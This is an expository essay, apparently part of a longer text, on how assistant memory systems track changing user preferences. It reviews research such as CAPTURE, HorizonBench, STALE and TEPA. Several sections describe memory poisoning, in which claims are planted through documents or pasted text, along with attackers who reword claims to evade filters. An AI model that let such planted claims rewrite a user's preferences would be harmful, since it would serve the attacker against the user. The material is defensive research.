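A memory system can set a claim aside instead of ignoring it, because the claim may be true. The document could be the minutes of a meeting in which the user did ask for shorter answers. CAPTURE, the memory system that Hossain and colleagues built, stores such a claim where it can't affect any answer and drops it after 14 days if nothing has supported it. The system can also add a preference on a new subject, or ask the user.

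CAPTURE stores lasting preferences, preferences for one setting and wishes for the current session in separate layers that fade at different speeds. Before a learned adjustment is applied, a lasting preference keeps 91% of its weight after nine days without confirmation, a setting-specific one keeps 41% and a session wish keeps 1%. Replacing a lasting preference takes at least two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session. This prevents a stray remark from replacing a lasting preference, but a user who sincerely changes her mind may have to say so more than once.

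### What source and timing can't settle

Simpler systems follow a fixed rule. Some trust whatever they read most recently, and others trust only what arrives in the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only a claim's source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference:

rate of accepting false changes + rate of rejecting real changes ≥ 1 − d

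Here d measures how well source and timing distinguish real changes from false ones. Any condition on source and timing is met by some share of real changes and some share of false ones, and d is the largest difference between those two shares that any condition can produce. In this theorem, a false change is one planted by someone else, so the theorem doesn't cover jokes or slips.

Suppose 80% of real changes and 50% of false ones arrive in the user's own messages, and timing doesn't help tell them apart. Then d is 0.3, and the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. A rule that accepts only the user's own messages reaches this minimum, since it accepts 50% of the false changes and rejects 20% of the real ones. No rule can do better, because any rule accepts the claims that meet some condition, so its acceptance rate for real changes can exceed its acceptance rate for false ones by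 at most d.

An attacker can also reduce d by making false claims arrive the same way real ones do. If 80% of the false claims also appeared in the user's messages, d would be zero, and no rule of this kind would do better than a coin toss. The general bound therefore uses the smallest d an attacker could achieve.

Hossain and colleagues estimated d for one fixed set of attacks, using 480 pairs of similar synthetic conversations. In each pair, one conversation contained a real change and the other a planted claim. They sorted the claims into 32 groups by source and timing and got d ≈ 0.335. On this sample, the two error rates of any rule that uses only those groups must therefore add up to at least 0.665. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages reached this minimum, up to rounding, by accepting 20.8% of the planted claims and rejecting 45.6% of the real changes.

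The rest of the history helps because it can show whether the user has recently revised the same preference or often asks for brevity before meetings. A separate classifier given the whole history was right 83.5% of the time on balanced data, so its two error rates add up to only 0.33.

### When asking pays

An assistant that asks the user gets information that no rule can extract from the log. But the question takes up the user's time, and the answer may be wrong. If real and false changes are equally common, always asking beats every rule based on source and timing when

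cost of the question + error rate of the answer < ½ × (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the lowest average error possible without asking. Hossain and colleagues put the loss of usefulness from delaying an answer by one turn at 0.094 and the error rate of the replies at 0.08, which add up to 0.174. The error without asking was about 0.332, so asking would be worthwhile. They call this comparison illustrative because the loss of usefulness may not be on the same scale as an error rate.

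The result also depends on how common false claims are. If only one contradiction in ten is false, an assistant that accepts them all is wrong 10% of the time. Asking about every contradiction would be worse, because each question counts as 0.174 of an error. With these figures, the assistant should ask when it puts the probability that a claim is false between 17.4% and 82.6%, and otherwise follow its best guess. The calculation treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. If a planted claim could do serious damage, the assistant should ask about less suspicious claims too.

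CAPTURE asks the user a question when its uncertainty about which of its six actions to take exceeds a threshold meant to limit it to one question in every twelve interactions. In tests on synthetic conversations, 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for a question.

### Following real changes without admitting false ones

The main test used 480 synthetic conversations with 96 simulated users. The conversations contained 132 real changes and 192 planted claims, as well as jokes, typing errors and weak hints that should not have changed the memory.

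| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims followed | Jokes, slips and weak hints admitted to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Source filter | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Recency followed the most real changes, but only about three more of the 132 than CAPTURE did, and it also followed half of the planted claims. The source filter followed slightly fewer planted claims from outside documents than CAPTURE did, but it followed 43.6% of those in text that users had pasted into the conversation, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE.

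Most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples, since the simpler model has neither CAPTURE's layers nor its continuous model of elapsed time. The layers do seem to help CAPTURE narrow an old preference when users want different things in different settings. It did so in 71% of these cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaced each contradicted preference with the new one.

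The labels came from the program that generated the conversations, and independent annotators agreed with them on 83.6% of 720 events, so the correct action is open to dispute in about one case in six. Most of the real changes that CAPTURE missed were ones that users had only hinted at.

CAPTURE's advantage shrinks against attackers who adapt to it. When Hossain and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the system worked and reworded claims accordingly, the share of planted claims that CAPTURE followed rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The source filter's share rose only to 22.1%, though the difference was not significant. CAPTURE still followed more real changes than the filter in the main test, but there would be little reason to prefer it for a service where security is the main concern. CAPTURE did better than the filter against claims written by twelve outside testers who hadn't seen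 the system, following 18.3% of them compared with 26.3%.

The researchers also collected real histories. Forty people used a neutral assistant without memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks, and labelled each preference the software extracted as genuine, temporary, limited to one context or wrong. The researchers then added six planted claims to each history and replayed it to every system. CAPTURE followed 12% of these claims, the source filter 15% and recency 43%. Judges preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without memory in 67.5% of comparisons, against 60.5% for recency and 58.5% for the filter.

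The difference between 12% and 15% is well within the margin of error. The replay also overstates how well any system that asks questions performs, because it answered those questions from the participants' stored labels, without error. Participants labelled only what the software had extracted, so the replay can't count changes that the software missed.

### Changes that users never state

In all these tests, some sentence contradicts the old preference, but in real conversations people often mention a new job or a divorce without adding that they now want different advice. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer these unstated changes. Its program first sets how a simulated user's preferences change and then generates six months of conversations to match, so the right answer is known.

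One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, at first likes stories when she needs emotional support. After several upheavals, she prefers step-by-step plans. Before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model must choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and a story that would have suited her earlier preference. There are 4,245 such questions about 360 users. Some test preferences that have changed, and others test preferences that have stayed the same.

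The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

When a user's preference had changed, the option matching the old one made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average. Errors spread evenly over the four wrong options would give 25%, so Li and colleagues conclude that models are biased toward outdated preferences. But nearly all of the excess comes from the 981 questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the old preference made up 38.2% of wrong answers. For the 3,264 questions generated by two other models, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%.

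A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models have trouble inferring a change. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations related to the preference or the event that changed it. Two newer models did no better with these than with the full history. The researchers then added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
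|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Searching the history for relevant passages doesn't solve the problem either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A user talking about a fire at her restaurant doesn't use the same words as a search for her taste in pep talks.

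Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench and report a "belief revision accuracy" of 78%, against 79% for recency. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies above, which measure the share of five-option questions answered correctly.

Each question in the benchmark has one designated answer. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the designated new preference for 52 of 60 questions. To make their program realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned. Participants named six preferences that each experience might affect and rated them before and after. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of 470 cases. The true share is probably lower, because this figure isn't corrected for retest noise.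 An assistant that rewrote its memory after every such event would usually be wrong, so it should instead ask whether the user's preferences have changed. HorizonBench can't give credit for asking, because models have to pick an answer.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested models on 400 unstated changes, with three questions about each. In one example, a user who enjoys cycling to work breaks a leg. A model might be asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", or asked for a commuting plan with no mention of cycling. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as a Seattle resident setting up utilities in Portland, it noticed the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but challenged a question that assumed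 the old fact only 30% of the time.

A broken leg is a change of circumstances, though, and the user may like cycling as much as ever. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling for now but keep the preference in memory, so that it can suggest cycling again when the leg heals. *PairPref* (2026) tests this judgement with 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference remains valid but its relevance changes.

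Preferences about the assistant's own behaviour also change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users over four months, with preferences about matters like how much the assistant explains and whether it checks before acting. Each user changed five of these preferences. An assistant that kept written notes chose the right behaviour both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for one without memory. Three systems that searched their stored memories did so in only 11% to 15% of cases. But the notes also often led the assistant to apply a preference from the user's private life at work, or the reverse. Where preferences differed between the two contexts, it got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. When told the current preference, the models chose correctly almost every time.

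An assistant can keep following an old preference even after the user states a new one if the old one stays in memory. In *TEPA* (2026), a memory that only added new entries succeeded in 13.8% of cases after users had completely reversed their preferences, because searches kept finding the old entries. The assistant needs to mark the old entries as out of date as well as store the new ones.

### When a profile changes but tastes don't

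An assistant can also change its estimate of a user's tastes because it learns something else about the user. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave three language models the same list of 25 films or songs that a person had liked and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female."

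Language models also respond to changes of wording, so the researchers compared the effect of the sentence about identity with that of three rewordings of the request that contained no personal information. They scored the difference between two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For GPT-5.6 Terra's film recommendations, rewording alone produced a difference of 0.495, and the sentence about identity produced 0.571. Across the models and datasets, the sentence about identity produced a difference 0.027 to 0.076 larger than rewording alone.

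Most of the change was therefore ordinary sensitivity to wording. Adding an irrelevant sentence would have been a closer control than rewording, since the identity sentence also made the request longer. But length wouldn't easily explain why, in all six combinations of model and dataset, the lists moved towards items more popular with the person's own group than with users in general.

Gan and Dong call this "preference drift", although only the model's output has drifted. The person's history is the same, and nothing suggests that her tastes have changed. When the researchers moved the group's favourites down the lists, the share of lists with at least one item the person later liked rose from 84% to 88%, though another measure of quality fell slightly. For these users, the group's favourites seem to have displaced some better suggestions.

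If an assistant learns a user's age and starts recommending different films, a service that monitors her choices may mistake the effect of the new options for a change of taste.

### The limits of asking

An assistant can correct a wrong guess about whether a user's preferences have changed by asking the user, but every question is an interruption. If it asked once every twelve exchanges, someone who had 24 exchanges a day would get two questions a day. The assistant should ask only when it is unsure and a mistake would matter.

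Asking clarifying questions also affects how people treat an assistant's answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. When it asked, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision the question had been about. An assistant that treats acceptance as proof that it has understood a preference would therefore become overconfident after asking.

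Some people have no settled preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask for them. In its study, participants answered questions about ten features of a sweater, such as the neckline, and the researchers counted only some kinds of response as settled preferences. Someone who had never thought about necklines might name one just to be helpful, and an assistant that stored the answer could later mistake a different answer for a change of mind.

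The wording of a question can also bias the answer. Suppose 20% of users agree to anything the assistant proposes and the rest answer correctly. If it asks "Should I switch to short summaries?", everyone who has changed their mind answers correctly, but 20% of those who haven't say yes. Overall, 10% of answers are wrong if half of the apparent changes are real, and 18% are wrong if only a tenth are real. Hossain and colleagues' condition for when to ask assumes that answers are equally reliable whether or not the user has changed their mind, so it doesn't cover leading questions. Offering both styles in random order should reduce the bias.

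Even a well-worded question can't undo the assistant's earlier influence. Suppose the assistant wrongly switches to short summaries in week six and asks about it in week twenty. By then the user may be used to them and say she likes them. Her answer may accurately report what she now prefers, but like Bob's endorsement of his new beliefs, it doesn't show what she would have wanted without the assistant's mistake. Hossain and colleagues' definition of a real change can't determine this either, since it relies on the user expressing or confirming the change. The assistant would learn more by asking in week six, before changing its behaviour, although the user would already have read six weeks of its detailed explanations.
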